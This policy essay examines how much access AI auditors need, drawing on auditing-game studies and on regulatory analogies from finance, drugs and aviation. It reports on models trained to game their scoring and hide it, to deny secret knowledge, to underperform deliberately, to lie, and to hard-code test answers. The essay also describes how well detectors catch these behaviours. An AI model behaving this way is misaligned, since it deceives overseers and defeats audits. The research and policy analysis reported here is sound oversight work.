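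In an auditing game, researchers train a fault into a model and ask teams to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that had only an API failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team was limited to the API. The result also doesn't establish whether the weights or the training data led to the success.

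In a later game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators who could alter a model's weights or internal activity assessed its harmful abilities much more rigorously than those who could only vary its inputs.

But black-box methods have done better in some comparisons. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to know something, such as the user's gender, and deny knowing it. White-box methods helped an AI auditor guess the secret in most settings, but the best black-box methods did better, with success rates above 90% for two of the three kinds of secret. In an earlier draft, white-box methods had looked unrealistically good on one kind of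 model because its narrow training had left obvious traces inside it, which is a reason to be careful with results from any model altered for an experiment.

*AuditBench* is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it not to admit this. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the behaviour after each investigation. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. All three were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

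White-box tools raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Part of the problem was that the agent used the tools' clues poorly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, and a white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

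These results probably understate how much white-box access would help a good investigator. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old. Sheshadri and colleagues write that how researchers package a tool for the agent matters as much as the technique itself, though packaging may matter less as agents become more capable. The best black-box tools needed more control over the text sent to the model than an ordinary chat product allows. An access order that grants only "the access customers have" could therefore exclude the most effective tools in the study.

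### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues argue that the debate about access has neglected the data and computing power an auditor also needs. In their study, published on 25 November 2026, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor for each of three audit tasks. They varied access, data and computing power together by changing how deeply the probe could access the target model, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was. They then scored each combination on examples not used to train the probe.

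Connecting the combinations of access and data that score equally gives curves like the contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, but not if an auditor with little access can't reach the same score with any amount of data.

**Fairness gaps.** The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

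Simple statistics would lead us to expect this, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. For the lender, a direct count based on 50 applicants from each group has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too large to measure a gap of 0.15 reliably. With 5,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 0.01. An auditor with this question should ask for permission to send thousands of queries and has little reason to ask for the weights.

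**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. For example, when the auditor asked about one loan applicant, the developer might report the model's opposite decision on a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured success with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

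With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's computation) closest to the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the one closest to the input raised it by another 0.05. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69.

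The simulated developer swapped the input but still handed over the model's real internal activity for the swapped input. A dishonest developer might fake that activity too. It would be simpler to keep the developer from coming between the auditor and the model, by using a supervised terminal or a secure enclave. For this question, control over the machine could probably replace much of the access to the model's internals.

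The third task, detecting lies, used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instructions.

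The hidden layer closest to the output, which was the first that the probe could see, added about 0.13 to AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Data also helped, especially when the probe could not see any hidden layers:

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, slightly below the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. More data therefore did not fully replace access, but a regulator might well accept the difference if the developer had a good reason to protect the model's internals. A demand for every layer would be harder to justify. Results also varied widely between models. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where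 deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for having no internals.

### How far the results reach

The lie detector did much worse on lies unlike those it had learned from. With all the data and full access, its AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. In one unfamiliar setting, where models changed their normal answers under pressure, its AUROC was slightly below 0.50 for two of the models. More transcripts often made this problem worse, and more access also made it worse for some kinds of lie. The probe may have learned to recognise signs that someone had instructed the model to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason. Auditors looking for new kinds of deception should therefore not expect much from such a detector, even with full access.

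A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If only one reply in a thousand is a lie, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would probably flag far more honest replies than lies, so somebody would still have to read a sample.

The contour charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would in a typical run. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used open models answering simple questions. The probes were also trained on examples with known answers, whereas an auditor examining a developer's own model rarely has 3,000 replies already sorted into lies and honest answers. Above all, Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documents, logs, weights or training data, though they suggest others could use their method to do so.

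### Proposed levels of access

Two proposals from January 2026 aim to standardise the access auditors get. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, and a higher level should justify more confidence in the audit's conclusion. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access to models | Access to company records | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, with several versions and filters on or off | Written statements, organisation chart, limited internal information | $300,000–600,000 |
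| 2 | Months | Some internal activity | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | White-box | Any record, with continuous access to safety-related messages | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Weights and tamper-evident logs | Everything, for several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At level 2, they can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas they sample, but could still miss deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not yet consider levels 3 and 4 feasible.

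*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access to clarify what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI means when it promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. All three give evaluators at least 20 business days, whereas the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. At the time, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

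Levels like these are useful in negotiations, because "level 2" is quicker to agree on than forty separate items, but they are less suitable for an access order. On Charnock and colleagues' scale, evaluators see full internal test reports and transcripts only at the highest level, which also includes white-box access. A regulator who wants to read one test report does not need to see the model's internal activity, and asking for the whole level would give the developer a good reason to refuse. Charnock and colleagues recommend treating the options as a menu, and companies need not give the same level of access in every category.

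Dividing access within an audit team also helps. Gomez and colleagues would let generalist auditors read policies and governance documents, while only technical evaluators could work with weights and adversarial testing logs, in rooms with no outside network connection. An auditor checking who approved a release would then have no access to the weights.

### When one kind of access can replace another

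Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but they also give examples of partial replacement. For instance, an evaluator who is short of time can get a more precise estimate from fewer samples by seeing the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. However, a full description of the training data may not reveal a hidden trigger that white-box methods would find much more easily.

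The two papers disagree less than they seem to. More transcripts can make up for a lack of access to a model's internals if both are evidence of the same thing, such as whether a reply is a lie. But if only one kind of record contains the fact a regulator needs, more records of another kind won't help. For example, a regulator can't find out what an executive knew on a given date by querying the model more times.

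When a question is about a model's behaviour and the developer offers a substitute for the access requested, as under managed access, the two sides could test the substitute on an open model with a known fault before agreeing to it. Otherwise they might discover only at the end of an audit that the substitute was too weak, which would waste much more work than the test requires.

These trade-offs also affect who can do the work. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and have nearly the same access as employees, with a larger number of outside auditors, who are more independent but have less access. Outside auditors who are allowed many queries could probably handle most fairness questions, which would leave the few embedded places for work that requires them.

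### Logs and messages

None of these experiments measures how much internal messages or company logs add to an investigation, although regulators often ask for them. Brundage and colleagues put log samples at level 2 and continuous access to messages at level 3, based on their own judgement of what auditors need. The Hugging Face investigation improved greatly when the researchers received more transcripts, but they also had more time, so this was not a controlled test.

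Researchers could run an auditing game in which investigators examine a company's records instead of a model. They could invent a developer and use AI to generate multiple versions of a year of its test reports, logs and messages. In half of the versions, the developer would skip a test it had promised to run. Some investigators would get only the reports, others the reports and logs, and others the messages as well. The researchers would compare how often each group correctly determined whether the test was skipped and how many irrelevant private messages it read. With AI agents as investigators, as in *AuditBench*, they could repeat the game hundreds of times.

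Invented messages would be tidier than real ones, and real employees might write differently if they expected an auditor to read their messages. The results would still be better than the current evidence, which is mostly the opinions of people who want access or want to refuse it.

### Access for the danger tests

In the worked example, the regulator's main question is about dates, so deeper access to the model would add almost nothing to the test reports, the access log and the hashes. If the access log is missing, records of how the developer allocated its computers might replace it, since any use of a large model by employees leaves some trace of the computing power it consumed.

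The regulator may also doubt the quality of the tests. An auditor could then repeat a sample of them, using black-box access to the tested version with its filters off and the original test transcripts for comparison. If the new results are much worse than the reported ones, the developer may have selected favourable results or put little effort into the tests. There is a good case for seeing the model's internals only if the auditor suspects that the model is hiding its abilities, and even then the order could begin with one hidden layer.

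Interviews and formal decision records, both part of level 2, might show whether somebody decided to skip the tests. If they don't, the regulator will need the messages of the few people involved. On Brundage and colleagues' scale this would mean level 3, with white-box access to every model and an engagement lasting years, but the regulator can ask for just four weeks of three people's messages.

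## How broad access affects candour and cooperation

If a regulator reads four weeks of three employees' messages, those three people will probably write more carefully afterwards, and so may their colleagues. Companies use this as an argument for limiting access. They say that staff who expect outsiders to read every message will write less down and copy in a lawyer whenever something worries them, and that the company will stop inviting outside researchers. The records would then contain very little for the next investigator to find, even with broad access.

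It is plausible that broad access reduces candour and cooperation, but people who argue this rarely offer measurements, and nobody seems to have measured these effects at an AI company. METR's concern about discouraging future invitations shows that auditors take the risk seriously, but not that companies would stop inviting them. Much of what a regulator needs doesn't depend on candour, because computers write access logs and training logs automatically. Candour does matter for messages, incident reports and a company's written criticism of itself.

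### What people do when others may read their words

The best measurements come from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had transcripts going back to 1976 and agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Economists can therefore compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read the transcripts.

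*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members of the US Federal Open Market Committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman about interest rates once they knew that transcripts of their meetings would be published. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to classify the topics members discussed, and found that newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, became more conformist but also came better prepared. The better preparation seemed to matter more. A regulator's confidential reading exposes engineers less than publication would, so the effect on them may be smaller, though an engineer can lose a job more easily than a central banker can.

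Google is the clearest example of a company changing how its staff write. In 2008 it told employees to be careful about what they put in writing, because it faced many lawsuits and regulatory inquiries. It also set many internal chats to delete after a day unless someone chose to keep them, and employees learned to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In the government's case about Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail".

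So people do write less and route worries through lawyers. But at Google this was largely company policy, and much of the threat came from litigation, where an opponent can use a careless sentence to win damages. The obvious remedy is a duty to keep records, with a penalty for destroying them. When the games company Epic sued Google, the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. Promising such a company that nobody will read its messages would reward that policy.

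There is also evidence that the effect can be small. Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in 2005, and Tony Blair, whose government had introduced it, later called himself a "nincompoop" for doing so because he thought it stopped officials from speaking frankly. Researchers at University College London interviewed officials and found little sign of this. They thought leaks and informal styles of government had done more to reduce written records. The finding is reassuring but tentative, because researchers can't count memos that were never written, and officials who have stopped writing things down have little reason to admit it.

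OpenAI has continued to make voluntary disclosures despite being investigated. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026, a month after Alabama's subpoena, the company identified six new incidents and published a playbook for reporting others. It might have disclosed more without the subpoena.

### Drug factories and their internal audits

The law on US Food and Drug Administration inspections settles some of these questions by record type. Inspectors may enter a drug factory at reasonable times and examine records, files, papers, processes and controls. But the law excludes financial data, pricing data, sales data other than shipment data, some research data, and personnel data other than the qualifications of technical and professional staff. An inspector can therefore check whether the person who tested a batch was trained to do it, but not what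 that person earned.

Keeping pay and pricing records out of FDA inspections protects employees' privacy and the company's commercial plans with little harm to safety, because these records seldom show whether a medicine is pure. But they can sometimes help explain why a medicine is impure. For example, managers might have skipped a test because they got a bonus for shipping on time, and the FDA would need some other legal route to the bonus records.

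Under an FDA policy guide, CPG 130.300, officials do not read or copy a company's reports on audits of its own quality programme during routine inspections. The stated aim is to encourage candid and meaningful audits. Officials may ask the company to certify in writing that the audits took place and that it made any necessary corrections. The protection does not apply in litigation, under a suitable warrant, or when a particular concern prompts an inspection of a clinical trial's sponsor. Inspectors can also read a factory's investigation of a defective batch, which the drug rules require separately.

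When internal audits are withheld from inspectors, a company can know of a weakness for years while inspectors see only a certificate. The FDA does not seem to have measured whether this protection makes audits more candid. It has since dropped a similar protection for medical devices. Under a regulation that took effect in February 2026, inspectors may read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. Manufacturers had warned that the change would make audits less candid. The FDA pointed out that they already showed these records to others who audit them under the international standard for device quality.

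Researchers should study how that change affected device makers' audits. If those audits recorded noticeably fewer serious problems after February 2026 than before, while drug makers' audits showed no such drop, the candour argument would have its first evidence from a safety inspection. No such study exists, perhaps because researchers would need the companies' cooperation to see the audits.

### Pilots' reports and crash investigations

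US aviation rules protect particular reports but not the underlying facts. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe their mistakes, and NASA's staff remove the names before adding the reports to a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use the reports to penalise anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an inadvertent mistake in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid the penalty.

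The system has collected more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many crashes they prevented, and some pilots surely file them mainly for the protection. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general similarly warned that employees could use a related programme, run with the airlines, as an amnesty.

A 2001 Danish law let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before, which shows that staff had been keeping many mistakes to themselves. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not explain the whole increase.

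The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes with help from the manufacturers and airlines involved. Federal law forbids anyone to use the Board's accident report, which contains its findings on the cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This makes it less risky for companies to help the Board reach those findings. The parties can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, so a victim's family can prove that a bolt broke but has to pay its own expert to explain why. The public loses very little, since the Board publishes its conclusions.

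A rule like the NTSB's would have limited value to OpenAI now, because it covers only private damages claims and California is suing as a public authority over the Hugging Face hack. It would matter more if Hugging Face or customers sued. OpenAI's lawyers may well advise against inviting researchers in after the next incident if the resulting report could become the main exhibit in such a case.

### Bank supervisors

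Bank supervisors can see nearly all of a bank's records. At the largest US banks, teams of examiners work year-round and read board papers, loan files and internal audits, a kind of record that drug inspectors normally don't review. A bank can also show its supervisor legal advice without losing the privilege against anyone else, whereas an AI developer in the Ninth Circuit that shows a regulator legal advice generally loses the privilege against others too.

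In return, the supervisors keep what they learn secret. A bank's safety rating and examination reports belong to the supervising agency, and the bank may not publish them without permission. Secrecy makes it easier for bankers to admit problems, and it prevents a poor rating from starting a run on deposits. An AI company faces no equivalent of a run, which removes one of the best reasons for so much secrecy.

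The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the drawback of keeping supervisory findings secret. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved findings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had near-total access and found the problems, but they did not make the bank fix them in time. Because the findings were secret, depositors did not know about them, and nobody outside could ask why so little was happening.

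### The case for continuous supervision

Bank supervision is also the model for the strongest argument against limiting access to a stated question. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes that legislators forbid companies from training models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision. Officials could then review internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and ask for more when something worried them. They could also choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence.

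Wills argues that this approach suits a field in which nobody can list the risks in advance. Supervisors would build up expertise over years and would hear of new abilities or internal uses of a model before the public did. He also expects supervision to encourage cooperation, because a company that is forthcoming can hope for lighter treatment. This prediction contradicts the candour argument, and he too supports his view with reasoning rather than measurements.

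The Hugging Face hack supports his main point. In June, no outsider would have thought to demand records about message boards, but a supervisor who regularly talked to OpenAI's researchers might have heard about them, since several already knew. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development.

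Good evidence shows that supervision changes how banks behave. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks that were not the largest in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks held safer loans without earning less or growing more slowly. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied savings banks in the American South-West after their supervisor moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its supervisory staff. The savings banks took more risks, and more of them failed.

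These studies measure the effect of attention from officials with power to intervene, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the officials seeing everything. Inspectors who are always on site also miss things. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but at Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid ate most of the way through the reactor's steel lid over several years before workers found the hole during repairs in 2002.

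Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that could offer them much higher salaries, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that their files would attract hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he supports supervision only where no other form of regulation would work and the stakes outweigh the risks of official discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets both conditions. He may be right about the few companies at the frontier, but this justifies regular conversations and standing access to safety records more easily than it justifies reading everybody's messages. A supervisor who hears about message boards over lunch can write down a question and ask for the relevant transcripts.

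Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests something similar for outside auditors. They would work inside the company and try to verify or disprove each of its safety claims. The claims would give them questions to start from, and working inside the company would still let them notice things they weren't looking for.

### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to supervisors that American AI companies have accepted. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both promised them employee-level access in September 2026. Amodei also said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

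A coalition of evaluation groups replied on 18 September with an open letter, which more than 100 people signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

- use several independent evaluators, none of whom depends on payments tied to the findings;
- protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- let them publish their findings and evidence, after a redaction process with a time limit;
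- give them the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties;
- let them speak to staff candidly and one to one.

The letter accepts redactions that protect privacy, security, public safety and "critical interests in intellectual property". The intellectual property exception leaves much of the argument unsettled, because someone still has to decide which secrets are critical.

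Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. A third person said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. A description of how a model was trained, for instance, may be both. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies held to strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

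The fear of leaks is reasonable, but control over publication does little to prevent them, because an evaluator who wants to help a rival can pass on information privately. Two other measures under discussion address leaks more directly. One would stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would be sensible for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would exclude METR, which works with both companies, from one of them. The other would have the company's employees watch the evaluators at work. That might be acceptable at a terminal holding model weights, but it would ruin an interview, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a manager's bad decision while a colleague takes notes.

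Staff may have more to fear from their employer than from an outsider. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article informed by work with AI whistleblowers, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of leaving companies to police themselves. A private conversation with an evaluator could make it easier for an employee worried about safety to speak, and encouraging candour would then be a reason to allow more access.

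### The terms agreed so far

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to see it and give the public reasoned conclusions. Stan reports that Anthropic keeps the right to review and sign off reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

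OpenAI named four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December on how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's staff can read selected internal tests, many transcripts and the hidden reasoning of a handful of models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and says its staff do not have employee-level access.

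Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. This is an improvement on June, when METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's whole post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is probably the most useful term in the agreement, because a company that refuses access can't hide it.

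The worst term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would learn least about the models that outsiders have no other way to test. Such a ban would presumably have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete, unredacted report, so someone with authority will read it, but that committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

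Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Both judgements are fair. OpenAI's agreements with the assessors also count against the prediction that companies stop inviting outsiders who publish unwelcome findings. METR published its account of the Hugging Face hack in August, and by November OpenAI had signed another agreement with it. Public alarm about AI probably encouraged OpenAI to sign, and that alarm may not last.

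*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles also include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days for the same purpose. A fixed deadline is fair for a flaw that others could exploit. But if the finding is that the company skipped a test, attackers have nothing to exploit, so a delay would mainly help the company prepare its answer.

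### The candour of the auditors

An evaluator who depends on invitations may also write less frankly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who is offered a job by the company he is evaluating and worries that he would lose both the job and any future access if his report were unflattering. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because its employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and because no such standard can remove the hope of being invited back. In his earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects that many of the evaluators share funders and former colleagues with the industry.

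Some White House officials and AI executives have similar doubts, according to Curi. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier companies. Such social ties are hard to avoid in a small field and don't show that anyone softened a finding, but METR has admitted that its relations with companies influenced its drafting, which makes the general worry hard to dismiss.

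Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is easier to fix than their friendships with developers' staff. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators with resident nuclear inspectors, but an AI developer, unlike a nuclear plant, can decline to invite its evaluators back. A law that let a public body assign evaluators for fixed terms would remove their fear of losing access.

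A second reader can also check redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR saw the unredacted report and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but they didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word that those passages were sensitive.

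### Access for political ends

Replacing invited auditors with officials solves one problem but may create another. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

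The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that findings might be altered or muted to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both would help, since its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. No one has shown that officials changed a finding, but outsiders would find this very hard to detect without published reports.

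Officials can ignore what a friendly company shows them and search an unfriendly company's messages for something embarrassing. Past retaliatory demands make the second possibility realistic. Bank-style supervision would be risky under these conditions because the secrecy that encourages companies to be candid also hides what officials do with the information. A supervisor of AI developers should have leaders with fixed terms, keep a record of what its staff looked at and why, and publish its conclusions.

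### Protections worth copying

The FDA's exclusions would suit inspections of AI developers. A regulator checking safety tests seldom needs salaries, prices or sales figures, and could still check whether the testers were qualified. It should keep access to records of computing power, which can be used when an access log is missing. An exclusion for research or unreleased models would hide most of the important information about how developers use their models internally.

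Routine internal audits could have the protection of CPG 130.300, but only until the regulator has a specific reason to doubt them. Danger tests must not count as internal audits. Otherwise, a developer could answer the question in the worked example with a certificate that the tests took place, and the regulator could not check it.

A neutral body like NASA could collect reports of near misses from engineers and remove their names. Nobody should be fined for an honest mistake reported promptly, but this protection should not cover deliberate concealment or stop a regulator from getting the underlying logs. Demands like Alabama's for the names of staff who raised safety concerns discourage such reports the most. A regulator should instead invite those people to come forward, and ask for names only if it can't answer its question without them.

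After a serious incident, the law could bar the use of an independent investigator's conclusions as evidence in damages suits, provided that the investigator publishes them and the facts remain available to everyone. Bank-style confidentiality is right for raw messages, weights and descriptions of unfixed flaws, but it should not cover a finding that a company broke its promise, because that is what the public most needs to hear.

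None of these protections will make people write down a decision they would rather forget, so the law should require a short record of important decisions. Before employees outside the testing team can use a new model, a named manager would sign a dated form listing the promised tests, their results and the reason for any postponement. The regulator would ask for this form first. If it was complete and matched the logs, the regulator would not need to read the three people's messages, but if it was missing, the regulator would have a good reason to ask for them.
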